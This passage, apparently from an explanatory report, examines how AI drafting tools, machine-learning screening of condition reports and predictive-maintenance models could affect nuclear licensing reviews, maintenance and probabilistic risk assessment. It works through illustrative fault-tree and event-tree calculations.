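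Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra also argue, in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), that the main purpose of licensing is for the people responsible for a plant to understand its risks and control them. Engineers gain this understanding by working out what can go wrong, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe. In the UK, they set out the result as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a language model writes the argument, the company may get the document without its engineers gaining this understanding. In the pump example, an engineer who has to explain why 100 litres a second is enough might discover that the plant needs more.

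Khlaaf and Guerra also expect AI to write convincing text with subtle errors and omissions that even experts would find hard to spot. They think a sufficiently careful review would probably take longer than writing the document without AI, and cite a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. That trial tested only programming, with tools from early 2025. The Idaho reviewers, however, expected to save time. Neither the trial nor their expectation shows how long a thorough review of a nuclear safety case would take.

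The two researchers also draw on a 2025 literature review by NASA researchers, which found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people supervising the work. This gap weakens confident claims on both sides. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* nevertheless calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The two researchers support nuclear energy itself. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe partly because people spend so much time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

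The Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and developers make similar promises about human supervision. The NRC's closest statement is about its own staff. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency intends its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, to make staff more productive, not to replace subject matter experts. The statement doesn't cover applications drafted with AI, although NRC experts would review those too.

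This reply addresses errors better than it addresses the loss of understanding. In the Everstar demonstration, that loss was probably small, because the safety analysis already existed and the tool mainly adapted it for another regulator. The objection is stronger for the Idaho trial, where the tool drafted part of the analysis. An expert who corrects such a draft learns something about the plant, but may think less about what the draft leaves out.

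Khlaaf also doubts that experts will keep this role. In AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, she says that slides on the Department's plans include eliminating human intervention. The Department says that AI could cut regulatory review cycles by up to half, and it plans a "reviewing agent" to check AI-generated documents against NRC guidance. Such an agent could find missing sections, but it may overlook the same mistakes as the drafting tool if both run on the same language model.

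### What slow review may miss

Expert review has advantages over decisions in a control room. Stein points out that reviewers have months to think, that several layers of staff examine an important finding, and that reviewers must justify their conclusions in writing. However, reviewers may be getting less time. Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reports new US deadlines of at most 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs.

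Stein is concerned that reviewers may gradually change how they work when they use AI for summaries, compliance checks and preliminary judgements. He writes about AI that assists the reviewer, whereas Khlaaf and Guerra write mainly about AI that drafts the application. The two problems would combine if a reviewer used one model to check what another had written. The table separates the evidence for his main concerns from what he anticipates.

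| Concern | Evidence so far | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: reviewers come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that all is well | Studies in other fields find that people monitor reliable automation less closely | The effect builds up over years of document review |
| Skill loss: reviewers can no longer judge an application without AI | Research on automation and accidents in aviation suggests that unused skills weaken | Regulators lose the ability to find an AI tool's mistakes |
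| Diffused responsibility: each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked | The experiment from the previous section in which teams did no better than individuals | The same happens across the layers of a licensing review |

Stein calls his contribution "anticipatory" and says that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because such use is still new. Verma and Williams likewise list the deskilling of regulatory staff as a possibility. Stein's closest example of an organisation's role in such failures is military. In 2003, after the Patriot missile system misidentified two friendly aircraft, US crews shot them down, killing three people. An analysis he cites attributes this partly to training that put too little emphasis on checking the system's output. The case shows that trained professionals can supervise a system in name only, but it is weaker evidence about a review that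 lasts months, because the crews had very little time.

The anticipated effects would matter a great deal if they occurred. Suppose a draft contains ten significant errors and three reviewers check it in turn, each finding 80% of the errors still in it. On average, 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08 errors remain. If the second and third reviewers rely on the first and find only 30% of what is left, the average is 10 × 0.2 × 0.7² ≈ 1. The review still has three signatures, but about one error gets through each time, compared with one in every twelve or so documents before. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones.)

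Regulators could use blind tests, as Stein recommends, to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Someone inserts errors into a document and records how many the reviewers find. If reviewers found 15 of 20 inserted errors and also 12 genuine ones, the document probably contained about 12 / 0.75 = 16 genuine errors, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that inserted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, which may be optimistic for omissions. Repeating the test every year would show whether reviewers were becoming less careful. A test like this on the 208 pages would have been better evidence of how well the expert checked them than the general praise is.

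### When AI drafts the risk analysis

Plants also rely on separate analyses of what could go wrong. A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, to the equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, are developing a method in which a language model drafts these trees:

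1. The model reads a description of a system and lists its functions and components.
2. It works out how they depend on each other.
3. It assigns failure modes to each component, such as "fail to start" for a pump, from a fixed list that the researchers took from existing fault trees.
4. An analyst reviews the result and can add or correct entries.
5. Fixed rules turn the reviewed model into a fault tree.

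The fixed list keeps the model from inventing failures, but it also makes the method partly circular. If the older trees omitted a failure mode, the draft and the analysis that should reveal it will omit it too, unless the analyst thinks of it. For example, trees built for pumps and valves are unlikely to include failures of learned components, such as a weld-scanning model that misses an unfamiliar kind of crack.

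An incomplete system description has the same effect. Kim and colleagues use the example of a cooling system with two redundant trains, each with a pump and a heat exchanger. Cooling fails if one component fails in each train, which gives four *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Suppose both pumps also depend on one power supply that the description does not mention. The supply is then a fifth minimal cut set on its own. If each pump and heat exchanger fails once in 100 demands and the supply once in 1,000 (illustrative figures), the probability of losing cooling is about

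$$4 \times 0.01^2 + 0.001 = 0.0014$$

The draft tree gives only 0.0004. An analyst who checks it against the same description would find nothing missing.

Inconsistent names for the same component can cause a similar error. Kim and colleagues list such names as a known problem, and their method standardises them. Without this step, a shared supply that appears under two names would look like two independent supplies, and the calculated chance of losing both would fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

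The researchers plan to test drafts by comparing their minimal cut sets with those of trees built by experts, but have not yet reported results. One of their measures is recall, the share of the expert tree's cut sets that the draft contains. In the example, the draft contains four of the five cut sets, so its recall is 80%, but the missing cut set accounts for about 70% of the failure probability. If the expert had also forgotten the power supply, recall would be 100%.

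Hazard analyses have the same weakness. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts map what controls what, then consider how each command could be unsafe. If the map lacks a connection, nobody considers the commands that pass along it. In 2024, Shorthill and colleagues tried GPT models on an STPA of part of the protection system of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor. They also tried the models on an assessment of diversity and defence in depth, which examines whether a shared fault could defeat several layers of protection.

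People also make these omissions, because they too work from old fault trees and incomplete descriptions. A language model might suggest a failure that the experts had overlooked, but the planned comparison would count this as a mistake because it treats the expert tree as the correct answer. Analysts would need to examine the draft's extra cut sets before discarding them.

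## How can a wrong maintenance decision disable safety equipment?

A fault in a standby safety pump may go unnoticed until an emergency, when the pump fails to start or stops after an hour. Maintenance staff try to find and repair such faults before then. Machine-learning tools now influence which problems they look at, how soon they act and which parts they inspect. A mistake in any of these decisions can leave a safety pump out of order while staff believe it works.

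### From an oil leak to a repair

Suppose a technician notices oil under a standby pump and writes a condition report. A supervisor checks the report, and a screening committee or, at some plants, a coordinator in each department decides how serious the problem is, which group will deal with it and what work it needs. After managers review the report, planners turn the repair into a work order with a priority. Mechanics might do the job that week or wait for the next refuelling. They test the pump afterwards, and the responsible group closes the report. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the US industry body the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), points out that plants have to find and correct such problems promptly.

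Few reports concern anything serious. A single plant has 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to Hess and Hodges's *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which Nuclearn wrote under contract, says that usually 80% fall into the lowest severity class, 19% into the middle and 1% into the top. At that rate, a plant with 15,000 reports a year would have about 150 in the top class. Screeners also look for *functional failures*, in which equipment can no longer perform a function that plants must track under a US regulation, the Maintenance Rule.

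Keyword rules handle these decisions badly. In an example from EPRI, a rule that searches for the name of an emergency injection system flags a report about an operator who was late to a training session on that system. A learned classifier can consider the rest of the sentence, but it learns from how people sorted past reports, including their mistakes.

The classifier does little harm if it picks the wrong department, because that department usually passes the report on. Underrating the severity is worse, because the problem might then never be evaluated. In the oil leak example, a low rating could mean that no engineer asks whether the pump would keep enough oil to run for the many hours an accident might require.

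### How often automated screening is wrong

A screening model usually gives a confidence score with each decision. Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE*, for example, scores whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality", the regulatory term for a problem that could affect safety. The plant sets a confidence threshold, and people screen only the reports that fall below it. At a company that EPRI calls Utility G, reports that meet the criteria go straight to management review with the fields already filled in. For these reports, the software makes the screening decision rather than just supporting it, although managers can overrule it.

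EPRI shows how a plant could choose the threshold by cost. If automating a report correctly saves $100 and a wrong decision costs $2,400, automation breaks even at a confidence of

$$\frac{2400}{2400 + 100} = 96\%$$

This treats all errors as equally costly. If overlooking a broken safety pump cost $1 million, the same formula would give a threshold of 99.99%. EPRI advises plants to start with very high thresholds, partly because confidence values are almost always somewhat inaccurate. It also warns that errors add up across the fields of a report. With 95% accuracy per field, only about 60% of reports with ten automated fields would have no errors.

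Some plants may already automate most of their screening. According to SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, Nuclearn's tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports in one case, saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time and maintaining "99.95% accuracy". SJF, an investor in Nuclearn, does not name the plant or say how the accuracy was measured.

The 87% is high compared with other figures. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes about 50% automated screening to estimate the time saved, and Utility G's first model for functional failures would have allowed about 40%. The tools may have improved since 2022, or the plant may have accepted a lower threshold.

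Even 99.95% accuracy would mean about 17 wrong decisions among the roughly 33,000 automated reports. If 1% of those reports belonged in the top class and all 17 mistakes were among them, the tools would have misjudged about 5% of the most serious reports. This is a worst case, but a single accuracy figure does not rule it out.

EPRI suggests counting errors by comparing the final record with the automated one, and expects that someone will almost always change an automated record if it was wrong. But if staff never look at a pump again because the model wrongly rated its leak as minor, nobody changes the record, and the plant counts the decision as correct.

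Independent measurements are less favorable. *Applying AI/ML Techniques to the Nuclear Operating Experience Program* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested four classifiers at Idaho National Laboratory. The classifiers had to find events that could start an accident during a shutdown, such as a loss of the cooling that removes decay heat, and assign each to one of six categories. Of the 207 test records, 38 described such an event.

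| Classifier | Reported accuracy | Events in the right category (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 81.6% | 0 |
| Random forest | 84.5% | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 13 |
| Support vector machine with selected features | 86.0% | 20 |

Naive Bayes reached 81.6% accuracy by labelling all 169 other records correctly, but it missed every event. (The counts for the last classifier do not match its reported accuracy, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) Ma and colleagues had only 480 records for training and concluded that the models needed improvement. Their models are also much simpler than current language models, so this is weak evidence about the error rates of today's products. The results do show why a plant should ask a vendor how many serious reports its classifier misses.

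Hess and Hodges, whose company, Jensen Hughes, offers such software, report that it missed no reports of high safety significance and produced less than 15% false positives. They do not say how many highly significant reports the test contained. If there were 30, missing none would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

People also make mistakes when they screen manually. EPRI estimates that they are 95 to 99% accurate on most decisions, though it calls this figure anecdotal. A classifier could be more accurate on average and still do worse on one kind of fault, because it tends to repeat the same mistake on similar cases.

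### Flagging defects and predicting failures

Other learned components are used to look for problems that nobody has reported yet. *Integration of Data Analytics with Plant System Health Program* (Mandelli, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four approaches to maintenance: repairing equipment after it fails, servicing it on a schedule, acting on its measured condition, and acting on a forecast of its remaining life. Models matter most in the last two. They also help with inspections, which can produce an overwhelming amount of data. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the ultrasonic data from a reactor vessel head as "miles of data".

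The table gives the likely harm from each kind of mistake.

| Learned component | If it misses a problem | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Report classifier | A repair waits or never starts | Staff spend time on a trivial report while others wait |
| Model that flags weld scans | The inspector may never look at the crack, which can grow until the next inspection | Inspectors check a sound weld again |
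| Model that predicts equipment failure | A worn part stays in service | Mechanics take a healthy pump out of service and may damage it |

A false alarm can make a plant less safe if it leads mechanics to take apart a working safety pump. The pump cannot protect the plant while it is in pieces, and the mechanics can put it back together wrongly.

In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, NRC staff (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) tested two networks for monitoring the pumps that circulate water through the core of a boiling water reactor. They trained both on output from a reactor simulator. One network was trained on four hours of normal operation to flag departures from it. The other was trained on 500 simulated cases of each of six malfunctions to identify the cause. Both used seven of the 46 recorded readings, including pump flow and seal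 pressure.

The networks did well on the six malfunctions, but performance dropped when Villarreal and colleagues simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, because the seven readings did not capture the leak well enough. A plant that relied on such a monitor could keep treating a leaking pump system as healthy. The researchers conclude that developers need to know which malfunctions the equipment can have and collect data that reflect them.

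Trials at plants have concentrated on less critical equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* describes a pilot with the utility PSEG Nuclear on the circulating water system, which affects electricity production but is not safety-related. Similar methods could later be used on safety equipment. A 2025 report for the NRC examines how advanced monitoring, including machine learning, could help meet the requirements for testing safety-related equipment, and uses reactor coolant pumps as its example. If monitoring replaced some periodic tests, a fault the model missed could stay hidden longer.

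### How long a fault stays hidden

The share of time for which a standby pump is out of order without anyone knowing depends on how often hidden faults arise and how long they last. If λ is the number of hidden faults per year and *D* the average time in years before staff find and repair one, this share is approximately

$$U \approx \lambda D$$

as long as the result is small. For a pump that gets tested regularly, *D* is about half the time between tests, because a fault can arise at any point in the interval.

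Suppose a pump develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years (all figures in this example are illustrative). The fault lets the pump start but would stop it after a few hours, so a short routine test does not reveal it. The only sign is a slow oil leak. If staff take reports of the leak seriously, they repair the pump after one month on average. If a classifier rates every such report as minor, the fault stays until the next overhaul. With an overhaul every three years, that takes 18 months on average. The two results are

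$$0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.17\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.02 \times 1.5 = 3\%$$

so the pump is unavailable 18 times as much, although it breaks down no more often than before. If the classifier underrates only one such report in ten, the average delay is 2.7 months and the unavailability is 0.45%.

A delay is much less dangerous when staff know the pump does not work. US licences usually give a plant a limited time, often a few days, to repair a safety pump or shut the reactor down. But that limit does not help here, because the low rating leads everyone to assume the pump still works.

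### One model for two pumps

If the same model guides maintenance on both redundant trains of a safety system, its mistakes can affect both. The table shows how often two pumps like the one above would be out of order at the same time if their faults arose independently.

| Average time to repair | Both pumps out of order |
|---|---|
| One month for both | 3 in a million |
| 18 months for one, one month for the other | 50 in a million |
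| 18 months for both | 900 in a million |

The chance of losing both pumps rises by a factor of 18 × 18, or about 320, because the same classifier underrates the same warning sign in both pumps, even though they share no physical defect.

An analyst who looks at each pump separately can underestimate this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the classifier has this gap, in which case it underrates the leak at both pumps, and a 90% chance that it recognises the leak at both. Each pump's average unavailability is again 0.45%. Multiplying 0.45% by itself gives about 20 in a million for both pumps, but the correct average is

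$$0.9 \times 0.0017^2 + 0.1 \times 0.03^2 \approx 0.00009$$

or about 90 in a million, more than four times as much.

Predictive maintenance could also make both pumps fragile at the same time. If a model overestimates the life of their bearings, worn bearings would stay in both pumps. Plants can reduce this risk by staggering the work, for instance by replacing one pump's bearing early regardless of the model's recommendation.

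### The diesel-generator study

Researchers at the University of Illinois have studied how maintenance links redundant equipment, though without an AI tool in the simulation. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, simulated two emergency diesel generators, which supply safety equipment when a plant loses power from the grid. They wanted to estimate the *alpha factor*, which analysts use to calculate common cause failures. For a pair of components it is

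$$\alpha_2 = \frac{n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of failure events that affect one component and *n*<sub>2</sub> the number in which a shared cause disables both. The industry value for the diesel generators is 0.0138, or about one event in 72.

The simulation models a single part, a brass coupling in each generator's lubricating oil system. Vibration slowly cracks the coupling, and a poor repair can leave it misaligned, which adds to the damage. The simulation covers 40 years in 12-hour steps. It tracks the crack in each coupling and whether staff detect the problem, decide to act and repair the part properly. A generator fails when the crack goes right through the coupling wall.

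The simulated alpha factor was about 0.0023, or one event in 430. This does not mean that the industry value is six times too high, because that value covers every cause of failure and the simulation only one. Bui and colleagues therefore combined the two in proportion to past failures. The coupling accounted for one of 52 recorded events, which gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.0023 + 51 \times 0.0138}{52} \approx 0.0136$$

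This is 1.6% below the industry value. If the coupling represented a broader group of three events, the result would be 0.0131, or 4.8% lower. Either way, the effect on a plant's calculated risk would be small.

Most of the uncertainty in the simulated value came from the probability of an imperfect repair, and much less came from the physics of the crack. Bui and colleagues explain that shared maintenance practices can synchronise wear in redundant equipment. They generally lacked direct data to check the simulation against, so the evidence comes from a model of one part rather than from measurements at plants.

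A machine-learning component could plausibly strengthen the link between two generators, but the study did not test this. The inference is strongest for a tool that drafts repair instructions, since one wrong instruction could misalign both couplings. A report classifier acts earlier, when staff decide whether a repair is needed, and the paper gives no estimate of how much that step contributed to the uncertainty.

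### Putting an AI maintenance tool into the risk calculation

In separate work, described later in the same paper, the group is building a model of AI-driven predictive maintenance. The case study is a simplified plant whose pipes slowly crack from corrosion under stress, which affects the pumps connected to them. The model has three main parts:

1. A physics simulation represents the real pipes and how they degrade.
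2. A "digital twin", a computer model that receives data on the pipes' condition, predicts how quickly they will move towards failure. It uses a random forest, a type of learned model that combines many decision trees, and recommends maintenance.
3. A model of the maintenance staff estimates how often they make errors and how long the work takes.

The results then go into a probabilistic risk assessment and a calculation of lost electricity production. Bui and colleagues treat the AI tool's transparency and staff's trust in it as influences on human error, although existing methods leave them out. The group has designed simulator experiments to measure these effects but has not yet published any risk figures.

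The case study may also understate errors caused by gaps in its equations for how cracks grow. The researchers both trained and checked the random forest against these equations, so the check would not reveal such gaps. The surrogate models described earlier have the same limitation.

### When wrong labels distort the failure rates

A misclassified report can also affect the risk calculation long after the repair. US plants send the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations records of equipment failures and of how often and how long the equipment ran. Idaho National Laboratory uses these data and other event reports to estimate failure probabilities and alpha factors. The NRC uses the estimates in its risk models, and Ma and colleagues note that the industry uses them as generic data in its own models.

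In 2023 the laboratory's analysts still read and coded the events by hand, but more of this work could be automated. Ma and colleagues suggested that their approach, if it proved accurate, could also help identify common cause failures. A program developed at Idaho National Laboratory already sorts work orders into failures and other maintenance, as part of a project that also analyses pump reliability. *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to track equipment from operators' notes.

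To see how an error could feed back, return to the pump with 0.02 hidden faults a year. In 500 pump-years of data there would be about ten such faults. If a classifier files four of them under routine maintenance, the recorded rate is 6 / 500 = 0.012. Engineers who want to keep the calculated unavailability at 0.17% could then let the average time to repair grow from one month to 1.67 months. The real unavailability would be

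$$0.02 \times \frac{1.67}{12} \approx 0.28\%$$

while the risk assessment would still show 0.17%. (These figures are illustrative, and no source reports that this has happened.)

Alpha factors are more sensitive to wrong labels because shared failures are rare. At the industry value of 0.0138, the 52 diesel events would include fewer than one shared failure on average, so a single wrong label could greatly change an estimate based on them. To recognise a shared failure, an analyst also has to connect reports about two components, and those reports may have different authors and dates. A classifier that judges each report separately could correctly label both as failures and still miss the connection.

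Errors can also overstate risk. When Ma and colleagues applied their models to more than 12,000 industry records, the models labelled about 2,100 as events that could start an accident during shutdown. The records contained only about 2,700 shutdown events of any kind, and the laboratory called the result "not ideal". An analyst who used those labels would probably greatly overestimate the danger of shutdowns, and a plant might then spend money on the wrong equipment.

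The same labels can also train the next version of the classifier. EPRI recommends sending later corrections back to the system so it can learn from them, but mistakes that nobody corrects stay in the data as examples of right answers. People can catch some of these mistakes by checking a sample of the automated reports, but EPRI expects plants to reduce this sampling as they gain confidence in the system. If one automated report in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 500 reports has only about a 39% chance of including at least one.

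## How does a fault tree trace an error to core damage?

A gap in a model's training data can lead to a reactor core melting only if equipment also fails and the operators miss or mishandle the problem. Engineers draw a fault tree to work out which failures have to coincide and how often they would. The tree starts with the unwanted event and works back to its possible causes.

A loss of main feedwater in a pressurised water reactor illustrates the method. The figures here are illustrative and differ from those in the simpler feedwater example in the first section. The reactor loses main feedwater once in ten years on average. The auxiliary feedwater system normally takes over automatically, but it fails one time in 1,000. Operators then have to cool the core by other means, and a learned component advises them. Its advice is wrong about 5% of the time. The operators fail with probability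 0.01 without the aid, 0.003 if its advice is right and 0.3 if its advice is wrong.

### From missiles to reactors

In 1953, the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which ran reactors for the US weapons programme, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would examine each link separately and combine the results into one probability. Eight months later the company realised that this method would not give realistic figures. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, and that neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

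Fault trees gave engineers a systematic way to search for those paths. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used them in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to slides by Rausand (2005). The nuclear industry began using them later in the 1960s, at first for problems caused by earthquakes. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the available failure data were good enough to predict accidents. In March 1972 he met Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to try anyway, using fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data, as Wellock describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

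The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. The study identified two broad ways a core can melt. One is a loss of coolant. The other is a *transient*, a disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, followed by a failure to shut it down or to remove the remaining heat. The loss of feedwater in the example is a transient.

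The study's executive summary estimated a one in five billion chance per year that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant. According to the NRC's later account, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team had little data and presented its very low probabilities too confidently. An outside committee praised the methods in its 1978 report, but the NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. The committee also recommended that the agency use fault trees more widely. That advice led to the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) called it the leading source on the technique.

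### Gates and basic events

The event at the top of this fault tree, called the *top event*, is core damage after a loss of main feedwater. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because the analysis becomes unmanageable if the event is too general and too narrow if it is too specific. The analyst looks for the top event's immediate causes, then for the causes of those, and stops at *basic events*, which are usually failures for which data exist.

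*Gates* connect each event to its causes. Below an AND gate, all the events have to occur for the event above to occur. Below an OR gate, one is enough. The tree for the example looks like this:

```
Core damage after a loss of main feedwater
  AND
  |-- Main feedwater stops (0.1 a year)
  |-- Automatic backup fails (0.001)
  |-- Operators fail to cool the core
        OR
        |-- AND
        |     |-- Advice is wrong
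        |     |     OR
        |     |     |-- because of a training gap (0.03)
        |     |     |-- because of a sensor fault (0.01)
        |     |     |-- because of an interface fault (0.01)
        |     |-- Operators fail, given wrong advice (0.3)
        |-- AND
              |-- Advice is right (0.95)
              |-- Operators fail, given right advice (0.003)
```

The first number is a frequency and the others are probabilities. For independent events with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*, the gates work as follows:

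$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) \approx p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

For the three causes of wrong advice, the exact OR formula gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0493. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.05, which is slightly too high because addition counts cases with two causes twice. Analysts call this method the *rare-event approximation*, and Vesely and colleagues say its result is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1.

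The wording of the basic events matters as much as the arithmetic. An event below an OR gate should be a more specific version of the event above it. For example, "valve closed by human error" can go below "valve closed". A training gap is not a kind of wrong advice, and it has no effect until an accident falls into it, so the basic event has to be "the advice is wrong because this accident falls into a training gap". If the analyst instead entered the probability that the model has a gap somewhere, which may be close to 1, the calculated risk would be far too high.

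AND gates need similar care. In the example, the 0.05 must be the probability of wrong advice in an accident where both the main feedwater and its backup have failed. An error rate measured on everyday events could be much lower. Likewise, the 0.3 applies only to operators who have received wrong advice.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

The automatic backup has a small tree of its own. Say it has two pumps that deliver water through one shared valve and start when the water-level sensors in the steam generators show a low level. The backup fails if the valve is stuck closed (*V*), if the sensors read too high and send no start signal (*S*), or if both pumps fail (*P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>). Writing "or" as a plus sign and "and" as a dot gives

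$$\text{backup fails} = V + S + P_1 \cdot P_2$$

These are the three minimal cut sets. A stuck valve and a failed pump would also stop the water, but that set is not minimal because the valve alone is enough. With probabilities of 0.0008 for the valve, 0.0001 for the sensors and 0.01 for each pump, the total is 0.0008 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.001, the figure in the larger tree.

The cut sets also show where the design is weak. If a rule says that no single failure may disable a system, the system's tree may not have any single-event cut sets, and the tree for this backup has two. A plant would normally have several valves and sensors, so in practice *S* would have to be something like a technician miscalibrating all the level sensors in the same way.

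To find the cut sets of a larger tree, an analyst or a program writes an equation for each gate, substitutes the lower equations into the higher ones and removes any combination that contains a smaller cut set. If the analyst treats the automatic backup as one event, the accident has four minimal cut sets, each of which includes the loss of feedwater and the failure of the backup.

| Remaining events in the cut set | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
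|---|---|
| Training gap; operators fail, given wrong advice | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.90 in a million |
| Sensor fault; operators fail, given wrong advice | 0.30 |
| Interface fault; operators fail, given wrong advice | 0.30 |
| Operators fail despite right advice | 0.285 |

The last figure includes the 0.95 probability that the advice is right. Many analysts would leave that factor out because fault trees mostly contain failures and the factor is close to 1.

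Large trees can have so many cut sets that listing them all takes too long. In 1981 analysts commonly kept only those with up to two or three events, because each extra event usually makes a combination much rarer. In this example, a limit of three would discard 84% of the risk, because the cut set in which the advice is right has three events and the others have four. Programs now usually drop cut sets with low calculated frequencies instead, which avoids this problem if the probabilities are about right.

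### From the event tree to core damage

A full risk assessment covers many accidents, and the same pump can matter in several of them, so analysts usually combine fault trees with *event trees*. The Reactor Safety Study devoted its first appendix, *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), to them. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as the loss of feedwater, and splits wherever a system or the operators can succeed or fail. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the splits. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documentation for the UK version of the EPR reactor, uses fault trees in this way to estimate how likely the plant's systems are to fail.

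The event tree for the example has five paths.

| Automatic backup | Advice | Operators | Outcome | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Core stays cool | 99,900 |
| Fails | Right | Succeed | Core stays cool | 94.7 |
| Fails | Right | Fail | Core damage | 0.285 |
| Fails | Wrong | Succeed | Core stays cool | 3.5 |
| Fails | Wrong | Fail | Core damage | 1.5 |

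Adding the two paths that end in core damage gives the frequency with the aid:

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times (0.95 \times 0.003 + 0.05 \times 0.3) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

Without the aid, the frequency is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 1.0 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

So the aid raises the frequency from 1.0 to 1.8 per million reactor-years, even though it is right 95% of the time and, when right, makes operators more than three times as reliable. Both figures are small compared with the NRC's benchmark of 100 per million for all accidents together.

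The formula from the section on operators gives the point where the aid starts to help:

$$q < \frac{0.01 - 0.003}{0.3 - 0.003} \approx 2.4\%$$

where *q* is the probability of wrong advice. The limit is so low because right advice removes only 0.007 from the operators' failure probability, whereas wrong advice adds 0.29.

The difference between 1.0 and 1.8 is not very robust, though. Vesely and colleagues warn that a factor of two probably means little when failure rates are known only to an order of magnitude. If operators failed 15% of the time after wrong advice instead of 30%, the frequency with the aid would also be about 1.0 per million. If the probability of wrong advice and the operators' response to it could each be three times lower or higher than assumed, the result would range from about 0.5 to 14 per million. An analyst could give each input a range and repeat the calculation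 many times with random values from those ranges to see how often the frequency is lower with the aid, but the ranges would still rest on judgement.

### Which events matter most?

An *importance measure* ranks the events in a tree by their effect on the result. *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given event. For wrong advice it is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3}{1.785} \approx 84\%$$

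Another measure, *risk achievement worth*, is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain. If the aid were always wrong, the frequency would be 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 30 per million reactor-years, about 17 times as high as before.

| Event | Share of the aided risk | Increase in risk if the event were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup fails | 100% | 1,000 times |
| Advice is wrong, for any reason | 84% | 17 times |
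| Advice is wrong because of a training gap | 50% | 17 times |
| Advice is wrong because of a sensor fault | 17% | 17 times |
| Operators fail despite right advice | 16% | 54 times |

The share shows where an improvement would help most. Closing the training gap completely would lower the probability of wrong advice to 2% and the core damage frequency to about 0.9 per million, slightly below the frequency without the aid. Fixing both the sensor and the interface faults would lower the core damage frequency only to about 1.2 per million.

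The risk achievement worth shows which faults a plant has to keep from getting worse. The sensor fault contributes only a sixth of the risk, but if a software update made it permanent, the aid would give wrong advice in every such accident, just as it would with a permanent training gap. An engineer who looked only at each fault's share of the risk might check the connection too little after an update.

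Calculating these measures for a large plant model takes a lot of computing. In *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation*, Xiao and Chen (2024) train a neural network to estimate the shares faster and test it on a simplified nuclear plant system. If plants used such a tool, its estimates would influence which risks get attention, including risks from other learned components.

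### When the backup and the aid share a sensor

The calculation so far assumes that the backup and the aid fail independently. Suppose instead that the aid uses the same water-level sensors that start the backup pumps. If these sensors read too high, the pumps get no start signal, and the aid advises the operators that the steam generators have enough water. The same fault then disables the automatic backup and misleads the operators who are supposed to step in.

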